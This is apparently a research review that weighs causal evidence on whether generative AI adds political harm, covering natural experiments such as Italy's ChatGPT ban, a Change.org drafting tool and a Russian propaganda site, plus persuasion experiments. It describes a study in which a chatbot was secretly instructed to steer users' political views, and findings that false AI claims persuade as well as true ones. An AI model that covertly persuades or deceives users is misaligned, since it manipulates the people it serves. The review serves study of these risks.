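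In 2017 Germany passed a law, known as NetzDG, that threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete clearly illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that anti-refugee hate crimes then fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Some hateful content was removed while Facebook stayed available, and violence fell where the earlier study's results suggested it would. This supports the German findings without depending on outages, but it is not an independent replication because two of the three authors also wrote the earlier study.

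### Where access to a tool matters most

In these studies, access to a medium had little effect where there was no suitable message or audience. Mobile internet did not change approval of the government where the state censored what people could read. VK had little effect on hate crime in cities where few people had voted for nationalists, and AfD page use in Germany mattered most in weeks with many posts about refugees. In each case, the interaction between message and tool seems larger than the effect of the tool alone.

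Fox News looks like an exception. Its effect was smaller in Republican districts, where one might expect the most sympathetic audience, and it brought more new voters to the polls in Democratic ones. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that Republican areas had fewer people left to convince. VK, by contrast, had its largest effect where nationalism was already strong.

The two results are compatible because votes and violence depend on different people. A channel gains votes by persuading people who are open to its message but would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for the other side. A hate crime needs only a few people who are already hostile, and VK could help them find each other without changing anyone's opinion. The persuasion rate leaves out everyone who already agrees, so it suits elections but would miss much of what a tool contributes to violence.

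Average effects can also hide large local ones. Bursztyn and colleagues found no consistent increase in hate crime across Russian cities overall, but their estimates for the most nationalist cities were large. If generative AI works similarly, a national study could find no increase in violence even if AI was adding to it in a few towns with an organised far right.

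## Natural experiments with generative AI

The designs described so far need places or people that go without a technology for long enough to serve as a comparison. Few exist for generative AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost anyone with an internet connection could sign up the same day, without waiting for a local transmitter or cable service.

People also choose whether to use generative AI, and a campaign that adopts a language model may hire staff or buy advertising at the same time.

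Researchers know where to look for harm from a radio station because its audience lives near the transmitter. With AI, users and the people they harm may live in different countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports that Russia had banned ChatGPT before April 2023. By that September, a Russian influence operation was nevertheless using an OpenAI model on DCWeekly, where it wrote for Americans. A comparison of political harm in countries with and without ChatGPT would have put Russia in the group without access and missed this operation.

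People in the comparison group can usually find another model. If a company withdraws its chatbot from a country, people there can switch to a rival's or download a free one. Comparing them with people who still have the chatbot estimates how much harm that product adds beyond its competitors, which could be zero even if AI as a whole adds a great deal. This is the right estimate for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it is weak evidence about whether generative AI has increased political harm.

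### Where access still varies

Some differences in access remain, and each could identify something narrower than the effect of AI as a whole.

| Source of variation | What it could identify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed regional launch | Short-run effect of access in the regions that got it first | People elsewhere use other models |
| Tool built into one platform | Effect of making AI easier to use there | Many users already had AI from outside |
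| National ban | Effect of suddenly losing one product | People get round the ban |
| Outage | Which operations depend on a model | Outages are too short to affect most harms |
| Language support | Effect on campaigns in languages that models have just learned | Models improve gradually |
| Change in safeguards | Harm that a company prevents by making its model refuse | Users can switch to a less strict model |
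| State law | Effect of legal risk on what campaigns publish | Laws cover only some uses, and states choose to pass them |

An outage of an AI model affects its users everywhere at once, so the comparison group must be operations that don't rely on that model. If a network of accounts stops posting whenever one model fails, its operators probably depend on that model. But operators can write posts in advance or wait a few hours. Counts of harm during outages would probably be too low to be useful, as in the German study of Facebook outages.

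Language support comes closest to solving the problem of borders, because a message in Latvian mostly reaches people who read Latvian. Once models become fluent in a language, researchers could compare what happens among its speakers with what happens among speakers of languages that models still handle badly. Such a study would include the entry effect. However, models tend to learn languages with little online text last, and the countries where those languages are spoken may differ politically from the rest.

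A change in safeguards would help estimate how much deceptive campaign material they prevent, which is the most practical question. Suppose a company makes its model refuse, from a certain date, to write about candidates in some countries. If deceptive material then grows more slowly there than elsewhere, the difference is an estimate of the refusals' effect, after allowing for people who switched to another model. The timing is a problem because companies tighten such rules before elections, when propaganda is increasing anyway.

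### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users there. Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked the work of more than 8,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers in Italy with those in Austria and France.

On a typical day, 2.4% of the developers who belonged to a company or other organisation published a new version of a program. In the first two working days after the ban, this share fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other countries. In the next three working days of the study, the difference was no longer detectable. Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and used Tor more. Both tools can get round blocks.

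Even the two-day drop is uncertain. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of developers, and only one of the eight estimates was significant. The ban also left other AI tools available. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology.

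Italy later lifted its ban on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal, both when the ban began and when it ended. Using both dates is a good check in principle, because an unrelated event is unlikely to reduce output on the first date and restore it on the second. But the check only works if people in Italy actually stopped using ChatGPT during the ban.

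Propagandists have at least as much reason as programmers to get around a ban of this kind with a virtual private network. Studying the ban therefore has the same weakness as studying an outage, because both mostly measure the effects of a few days' disruption.

### A writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. After six months of tests on some users, the company gave it to everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October. Australians got it in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses this eleven-week gap as a natural experiment.

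They collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. The main comparison uses about 279,000 English-language petitions from the four countries. Of these, 42,111 date from the eleven weeks and the rest from before the tests. They left out the test period because they couldn't tell which users had the tool. They used difference-in-differences to compare the three countries with the tool to Australia. No country gained access during the eleven weeks, so the usual problem with staggered rollouts doesn't arise.

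| Measure | Typical level | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |

Petitions became 49% longer and 23% more similar to one another, and their vocabulary became more varied and more formal. "Implement" became a common verb in titles. Petitions did not gain more support after these changes. The share with a comment appeared to fall, though chance could explain the drop, and the share that reached ten signatures did not rise. Results were similar for higher thresholds and total counts.

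Independent raters scored 417 petitions, about half from before the tool and half from after it, and judged the later ones more persuasive by 0.86 of a standard deviation and better written by 0.96. Before the tool arrived, petitions with higher ratings were also more likely to attract a comment, but afterwards that link disappeared. Good writing may once have been a sign that the organiser had put in work and would go on to promote the petition, but the tool made good writing available to everyone.

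Corpus and colleagues offer similar explanations, but the data can't distinguish between them. People who let a model write their petition may feel less attached to it and share it less, and most petitions depend on friends and social media for signatures. The tool may also have improved the style but not the substance, as titles became slightly less concrete. Readers might distrust text that sounds like AI, although Change.org did not tell them about the tool.

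#### Did the tool bring in new campaigners?

Making petitions easier to write might have attracted people who would otherwise never have started one. To test this, Corpus and colleagues forecast the number of petition writers from earlier trends and seasonal patterns. They could not use Australia as a comparison because the number was following different trends in the four countries even before the tool. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, with a plausible range from 2,167 below to 1,263 above, so there is no sign that the tool attracted new writers. But anyone who needed help with writing could have used ChatGPT since the previous November, so some newcomers may have started before the tool was introduced.

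A change in who was writing could also have hidden an improvement, for instance if weaker writers had replaced stronger ones. To check this, Corpus and colleagues looked at 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for their second petition, that petition was 39% longer than the first, and the share with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. That fall can't be attributed to the tool, because second petitions tend to do worse anyway, and people who had the tool both times saw an even larger fall. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the tool was helping individual writers while the average stayed flat.

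#### What the Australian comparison measures

People in Australia, where the built-in tool had not launched, still used AI. In the last full week of the comparison, a classifier trained to recognise the tool's style labelled 67.9% of petitions in the three launch countries as AI-written, compared with 27.7% in Australia. Some of the Australian petitions may have been mislabelled, but many Australians were presumably pasting in text from ChatGPT. The study therefore estimates the effect of having a convenient built-in tool compared with whatever people used without it, including other AI.

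Access raised the share of AI-written petitions by about 40 percentage points in that week. If access affected comments only through those extra AI-written petitions, dividing its estimated effect on comments by 0.40 gives the effect of using AI to write one of them. The result is a loss of about 6 points, with an interval from a loss of 16 to a gain of 3. This estimate is rough because the 40 points come from a single week, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

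Relying on one comparison country is a weakness. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the period, and this could have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others signed. Corpus and colleagues got similar results with a combined comparison built from Australia, New Zealand and India. They also tested a false launch date a year earlier, in October 2022, and found no effect, as expected.

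#### What carries over to propaganda

Petitions are a harmless analogue of propaganda, and signatures are an intermediate outcome, but the study is still useful because it measures, outside the laboratory, what happens between producing a text and winning support for it. It backs Simon and Altay's argument that better text does little for someone who has no new way of reaching readers. The finding also held for the 17,051 later petitions about government and politics, which are the closest to campaign material and did not even get longer.

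Petition writers differ from propagandists in ways that limit the comparison. Most people on Change.org write one petition about one cause and gain nothing by writing a hundred, whereas a propagandist can benefit from producing many messages. An influence operation also has its own accounts to spread what it writes, so it doesn't depend on an author's enthusiasm. It can test different versions and keep the ones that work, while Change.org's users all got drafts from the same model with the same hidden instructions. Those shared instructions probably explain much of the increase in similarity. An operator whose fake accounts have to look like different people could avoid that similarity by varying the instructions.

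The tool also dates from 2023. Current models write better, but readers did not reward the improvement that raters saw in 2023, so it is unclear whether they would reward a further one.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly provides evidence from real propagandists but has no comparison group. Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI in September, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period.

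DCWeekly's content changed as well. Before the switch, it copied mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Afterwards it drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 for mentions of guns and crime. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Much of the October news was about war, but both increases remained after Wack and colleagues allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

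They also report that topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This figure measures how many topics an article mixes together, averaged over all articles, so a site could raise it by publishing the same mixture every day. The new sources are better evidence that the site broadened its coverage.

Notes that the model left in published articles show that, besides rewriting articles, it scored possible source articles for importance. It gave a story about a threat to police officers a score of 75, with a paragraph explaining why. The operators presumably used the scores to choose what to run. An experiment that compares only human and AI writing would not measure the time saved by this scoring.

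#### What one site cannot show

DCWeekly's operators may have received more money or staff in September and adopted AI as part of a relaunch, in which case some of the increase would have happened without AI.

Wack and colleagues argue that AI made the new sources usable, since a model can translate Russian articles and give a Fox News report the cynical tone the operators wanted. If so, the change in sources is part of AI's effect, and a study that adjusted for it would underestimate that effect. If the operators had planned to change sources anyway, a study that didn't adjust for it would overestimate the effect. The articles alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

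Wack and colleagues also ran a regression discontinuity analysis and found a jump in weekly output at the date of the switch. This method normally relies most on the weeks nearest the cut-off, but the site published unusually little in the weeks just before it. A comparison with a similar site in the same network that kept copying by hand would have been far more informative. So would data from several sites that adopted AI at different times, because an unrelated relaunch is unlikely to coincide with the switch at every site.

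#### Were the AI articles more persuasive?

The survey is stronger evidence because Wack and colleagues could randomise it. They took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. After reading, people said how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison comes close to measuring the uplift per reader, since copying articles was the operators' actual next-best option. But it covers only twenty articles on one subject, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds were equally persuasive.

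The study gives figures for the site's output and the persuasiveness of its articles, but not for how many people read the site or what they did afterwards. It therefore cannot show how much political harm, if any, the switch to AI added.

### Reddit after ChatGPT's release

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) treat the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. They studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Everyone there got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so the researchers used the previous year as the comparison. They subtracted the change in comments after 30 November 2021 from the change after 30 November 2022, to remove the effect of anything that happens every winter.

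To measure political slant, the researchers counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". The scale runs from −1 for the most liberal comments to +1 for the most conservative. They sorted people into liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning groups by the average slant of their comments from June to the end of November 2021.

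Wang and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning commenters' posts became more liberal and conservative-leaning commenters' posts became more conservative. They describe the shift as large enough to move a middling partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile. The researchers suggest that people were using ChatGPT to write replies, and that these replies tended to agree politely with whatever they were answering.

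#### The polarisation comes from the comparison year

The regression results can be split into the change in each year.

| Authors | Change after 30 November 2021 | Change after 30 November 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Slant hardly changed in the winter when ChatGPT came out. The whole estimate comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre.

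The way the researchers sorted people could have produced that movement. Someone with no particular leaning who happened to use a few Republican phrases in October 2021 would be put in the conservative-leaning group. The same comments would also count towards the group's average before 30 November 2021, because the sorting period overlaps with the "before" months of the comparison year. By January the person would be writing normally again and would appear to have moved left, an effect called regression to the mean. The 2022 data do not overlap with the sorting period and show no such movement, so subtracting the comparison year's movement makes 2022 look polarised.

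This explanation also fits the finding that the effect was about four times as large among people who rarely commented, because a few chance phrases matter more in an average of five comments than in an average of five hundred. Wang and colleagues think instead that occasional commenters relied more on AI, and point out that this group's comments became about three words longer relative to the year before. But that difference, too, comes from the comparison year, since the length of the group's comments hardly changed in the winter of ChatGPT's release.

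#### The placebo tests

To check for other causes, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates. Moving the date back a year gave estimates of +0.0033 for liberal-leaning authors and −0.0030 for conservative-leaning ones. Moving it back six months gave +0.0036 and −0.0020. Because these estimates have the opposite sign to the main result, the researchers conclude that Reddit was not already becoming more polarised.

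A placebo test should show no effect, but these showed effects about as large as the one they were meant to check. Regression to the mean predicts both results. Moving the date a year earlier makes the winter of 2021 the treated period instead of the comparison, which reverses the sign of the effect. Moving it six months earlier instead puts the comparison year's cut-off at the end of May 2021, just before the sorting period begins, so people seem to become more partisan at that point. Sorting people by comments made before all the periods studied would avoid the problem.

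#### The midterm elections

The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, but held no national election in the autumn of 2021. A seasonal comparison of the two years therefore cannot remove any effect the election had. Wang and colleagues used election day as another false release date and found that both groups moved very slightly to the left. This is reasonable evidence that the election did not cause the apparent polarisation.

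They report no such test for hostility, where the election is a more serious rival explanation. Hostility fell by about 0.004, or 3% of a standard deviation, in the winter of ChatGPT's release, and barely changed the year before. Regression to the mean in political slant would not produce that drop. But the "before" months of 2022 include the whole autumn campaign, and arguments may have cooled once it was over.

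The election explains two further findings at least as well as ChatGPT does. Hostility fell more among frequent commenters, who showed few signs of using AI, and it also fell in comments that the researchers classified as human-written. The researchers suggest that polite AI comments had changed the tone of the forum for everyone, but the end of a campaign would do that too.

The classification is doubtful. It relies on a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for a much older model. The detector gave the median comment only a 16.5% probability of being human, although most of the comments predate ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues counted the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted, so they would have labeled many comments AI-assisted in any year.

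We can therefore learn little about AI's effects from either the more partisan wording or the fall in hostility. Even if AI caused both, more partisan wording is not political harm, and a fall in hostility would at most suggest that harm had become less likely.

### State laws and campaign content

American states have passed laws on AI in elections at different times, which gives researchers another source of variation. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states banned deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to label it. Gueorguieva and colleagues used their data on candidates from 2023 to 2025 to test whether campaigns under such laws produced less AI content.

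The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a campaign's text and images the detectors attribute to AI. Candidates used more AI on X than on their websites. Average scores rose over the period, with significant increases between 2024 and 2025 in races for the House of Representatives and state legislatures, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any law look useless or harmful.

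Gueorguieva and colleagues instead used two-way fixed effects, which compare changes within each state with changes in the others. They also adjusted for party, funding, incumbency and the partisan lean of the district. The estimates below use a transformed version of the score, and a negative number means less AI content under a law.

| Candidates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
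| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the researchers conclude that the association is limited to federal races. The figures do not quite support this, since the estimate for state races is similar and its interval includes the federal estimate. The municipal result is based on 144 candidates and does not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

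Another of their regressions, which does not restrict the comparison to changes within states, appears to show the opposite. Candidates subject to a ban had about 15% more AI content than those with no law, and candidates subject to a labelling rule had about 6% more. States may have passed laws because campaigns there were already using AI heavily. The estimated effect of the laws therefore depends greatly on which candidates serve as the comparison.

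Gueorguieva and colleagues describe all these results as associations and do not claim that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. States passed their laws at different times, so staggered adoption could also bias the estimates if a law's effect grows as campaigns learn about it. The study has little data for checking this, because it covers only three years and two of them had few elections.

The laws and the measurements also cover different things. Most laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, often only in the last one to four months before an election. The detectors count all AI content, including a harmless biography that a candidate's staff wrote with ChatGPT, and the study leaves out video. A law could stop every deepfake in a state without noticeably changing these scores. Campaigns might also misunderstand the law and use less AI for ordinary writing, which would lower the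 scores without preventing any deception.

State laws would help researchers estimate harm only if the laws changed how much deceptive AI content voters saw. Researchers could then check whether fewer people missed the vote or went to the wrong polling place. So far there is weak evidence that the laws changed the amount of AI content in general, and the study did not measure deceptive content or what happened to voters. The researchers propose their figures as a baseline for later elections, when more states will have had laws in force for longer.

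## Randomised experiments on AI persuasion

Almost anyone can now use generative AI, so researchers who want to compare people with and without it usually have to create the two groups themselves. They recruit survey participants, randomly assign what each person reads or talks to, and then ask for their opinions. But many of these experiments do not measure uplift.

### Why an experiment needs a human arm

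Many studies compare people who discuss politics with a chatbot to people who have a neutral chat, so they measure the combined effect of the message and the tool. To estimate uplift, a study also needs a human arm, meaning a group that gets the same message by the best means available without AI, such as a professional advertisement or a trained canvasser.

A weak human arm makes AI's uplift look too large. For example, a chatbot's lead over an untrained survey-taker overstates what it would add for a campaign that can hire professionals. The neutral arm is still useful because, without it, a tie between AI and humans could mean that neither changed anyone's mind.

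Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that even two of the most comprehensive studies of persuasive chatbots, covering 19 and 12 models, had no arm with human campaign material.

### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with a suitable human-written comparison, used real propaganda. It took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran, including one claiming that the United States had invented reports of a Syrian chemical attack. For each topic, the team gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles to show the style, and had it write three versions.

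In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. They also gave their opinion on the other four without reading anything.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all versions | 43.5% |
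| GPT-3, without two versions that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and examples | 46.4% |
| The same, using only the best version on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, which was 3.9 points less than the human-written originals did. If the experiment hadn't also tested the originals, it would have produced only the first number, which a reader could easily mistake for the harm that AI adds.

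The comparison behind the 5.3-point uplift in the last row favours the model. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best versions using the survey answers themselves, and picking the highest of three noisy results exaggerates how good that version is. The human propagandists had only one article per topic. A fairer test would have let them write three and keep the best.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. Wack and colleagues used almost the same design for their survey on DCWeekly and also found that the switch to AI had not made readers less willing to share the articles.

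Both surveys leave out any gain from producing more articles or spending the savings on distribution.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues compared AI and human persuasion using chatbot conversations rather than articles, in two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, run in December 2024, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Participants in the human-message group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case by talking about former students. The researchers chose this video as a demanding benchmark because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier research.

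On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects had fallen to 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be human.

The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also added two issues, transgender people's use of public toilets and the minimum wage. Chatbots and advertisements won over nearly the same share of people, and the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale. Newer models have since replaced both versions of Claude.

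#### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost a campaign, counting the expense of getting anyone to receive the message as well as its effect on those who did. The formula is

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / lasting effect per person reached

In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points in the follow-up survey, which the researchers used as the lasting effect. A conversation cost $2.39 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so each persuaded voter cost 2.39 / 0.05, or $48. Unpaid volunteers recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering a dollar for a chat reduced that to $53. Running the model accounted for about five cents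 of the cost of each conversation, and nearly all the rest was spent on recruiting participants.

For the human side, Chen and colleagues used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, which is $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than people in a survey, so they asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points and gave a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

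They applied no such discount to the chatbots. The result depends almost entirely on that choice, as a recalculation with other discounts shows.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as published) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341–526 |
| 100% for both | $1 | $48–74 |

Even if chatbots kept their full experimental effect outside the study, advertisements would be cheaper as long as they kept more than about 2% of theirs. Chatbots probably deserve a smaller discount than advertisements, because someone who types a reply is at least paying attention. But the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less engaged than Prolific's participants, so applying no discount is too generous to chatbots. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding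 exercise and chose cautious figures for the human side. The published costs are best read as a limit on how much cheaper chatbots could have been, and they don't show that chatbots were cheaper.

Scale also limited how many voters could be persuaded. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them under the 1% discount, or 294,000 under the median expert's discount.

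*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reported the cost estimates to a general audience in July 2026, along with the finding that chatbots and traditional methods performed equally well. Those results came from older models, and experiments with newer ones had already found a difference between chatbots and traditional methods.

### Newer models against expert humans

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the immigration test with four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average and a campaign video raised it by 13.5, an uplift of 6.8 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The human video failed to load, so the researchers took an estimate from their earlier experiment and adjusted it to 5.9 points for the new sample. That comparison is weaker because they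 did not randomly assign participants between the two studies. A further experiment that November tested GPT-5 and other models but had no human arm, so it can't be used to estimate uplift.

The newer chatbots also wrote more, which may account for some of the improvement. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, compared with 281 in the second of the 2025 experiments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, made up of four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control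 group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had strong incentives. The tournament winners in the table below placed highest among 1,154 contestants over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

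| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI beat every group by more than chance could explain. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance.

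These points are positions on a 100-point scale, whereas a point in the American studies is one person in a hundred moving into support. The points can't be compared directly, but the ratios between AI and human persuasiveness are roughly comparable. AI was about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advertisement in the American study, and between 1.4 and 1.9 times as persuasive as the British experts.

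#### Speed and volume

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an arm that limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. In that arm, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasion. The evidence on speed and length is strong because it comes from random assignment, but the explanation about claims is less certain. Chen and colleagues' 2026 study found that telling models to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT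 less so, with no overall benefit. It also found that conversations with more sources and numbers did not change opinions more.

In the British experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that the AI had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A campaign that instructs a model to lie may therefore lose little persuasive power.

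The human persuaders were a strong comparison group, but not quite the best alternative a campaign would have without AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers to paste. It could also send voters a long, fact-filled article by a human writer, which no arm of the experiment tested. Since the AI's lead came from speed and volume, either method might close part of the gap.

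#### Money and time

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another pound, neither effect was detectable.

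The effects on opinions also faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant.

### What better persuasion does to the cost

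Chatbots and human videos were equally persuasive in the 2025 experiments, so a chatbot that is now 50% more persuasive might have a lasting effect of 7.5 points instead of 5. The table below applies this and other assumptions to the original formula and keeps the cost of a conversation at $2.39 to $3.68.

| Assumption | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimate | 5 | $48–74 |
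| 1.5 times as persuasive | 7.5 | $32–49 |
| 1.9 times as persuasive | 9.5 | $25–39 |
| 20.3 points at first, with 14% left after ten months | 2.8 | $85–131 |
| 1.5 times as persuasive, with 14% surviving outside a survey | 1.05 | $228–350 |

The 14% in the fourth row is the share of the AI's effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found at their follow-up. It matches the median expert's discount by coincidence.

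Greater persuasiveness cuts the cost by a third to a half, but the election date and the discount for real-world conditions both affect it more. All the chatbot figures are well above the $7 that an advertisement would cost with the median discount. For a campaign that can buy advertising, the chatbot's advantage in conversation still doesn't make up for the cost of getting people to start one.

The result is different for an operation that would otherwise hire people to chat. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary participants, 14 minutes of a person's time costs £2.80, compared with a few cents for the model. Suppose that finding a listener costs about $2.50, a person's time $3.50 and running the model five cents. The same budget then buys 2.4 times as many conversations with AI. Since each is also 2.7 times as persuasive as one with an ordinary participant, a dollar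 spent on AI changes opinion more than six times as much as a dollar spent on hiring people. Uplift could therefore be large for a campaign that would otherwise hire people to talk to voters, and close to zero for one that would otherwise use television.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a chatbot could secretly instruct it to promote a political position to people who already use it every day, without buying any advertisements. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this would work.

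They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and images, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026 the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three arms:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
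- Another 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

In the hidden instruction, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to raise basic income only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. They chose this subject because few people have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about work, money or AI. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

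The chatbot had fewer openings to raise basic income than expected, and after five weeks only a third of the covert arm had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert effect would equal 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the overt effect would equal 21.

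#### How much of the gap is exposure?

The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so it is an average that includes the 40% who never saw a mention. If the instruction had no effect on them, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057.

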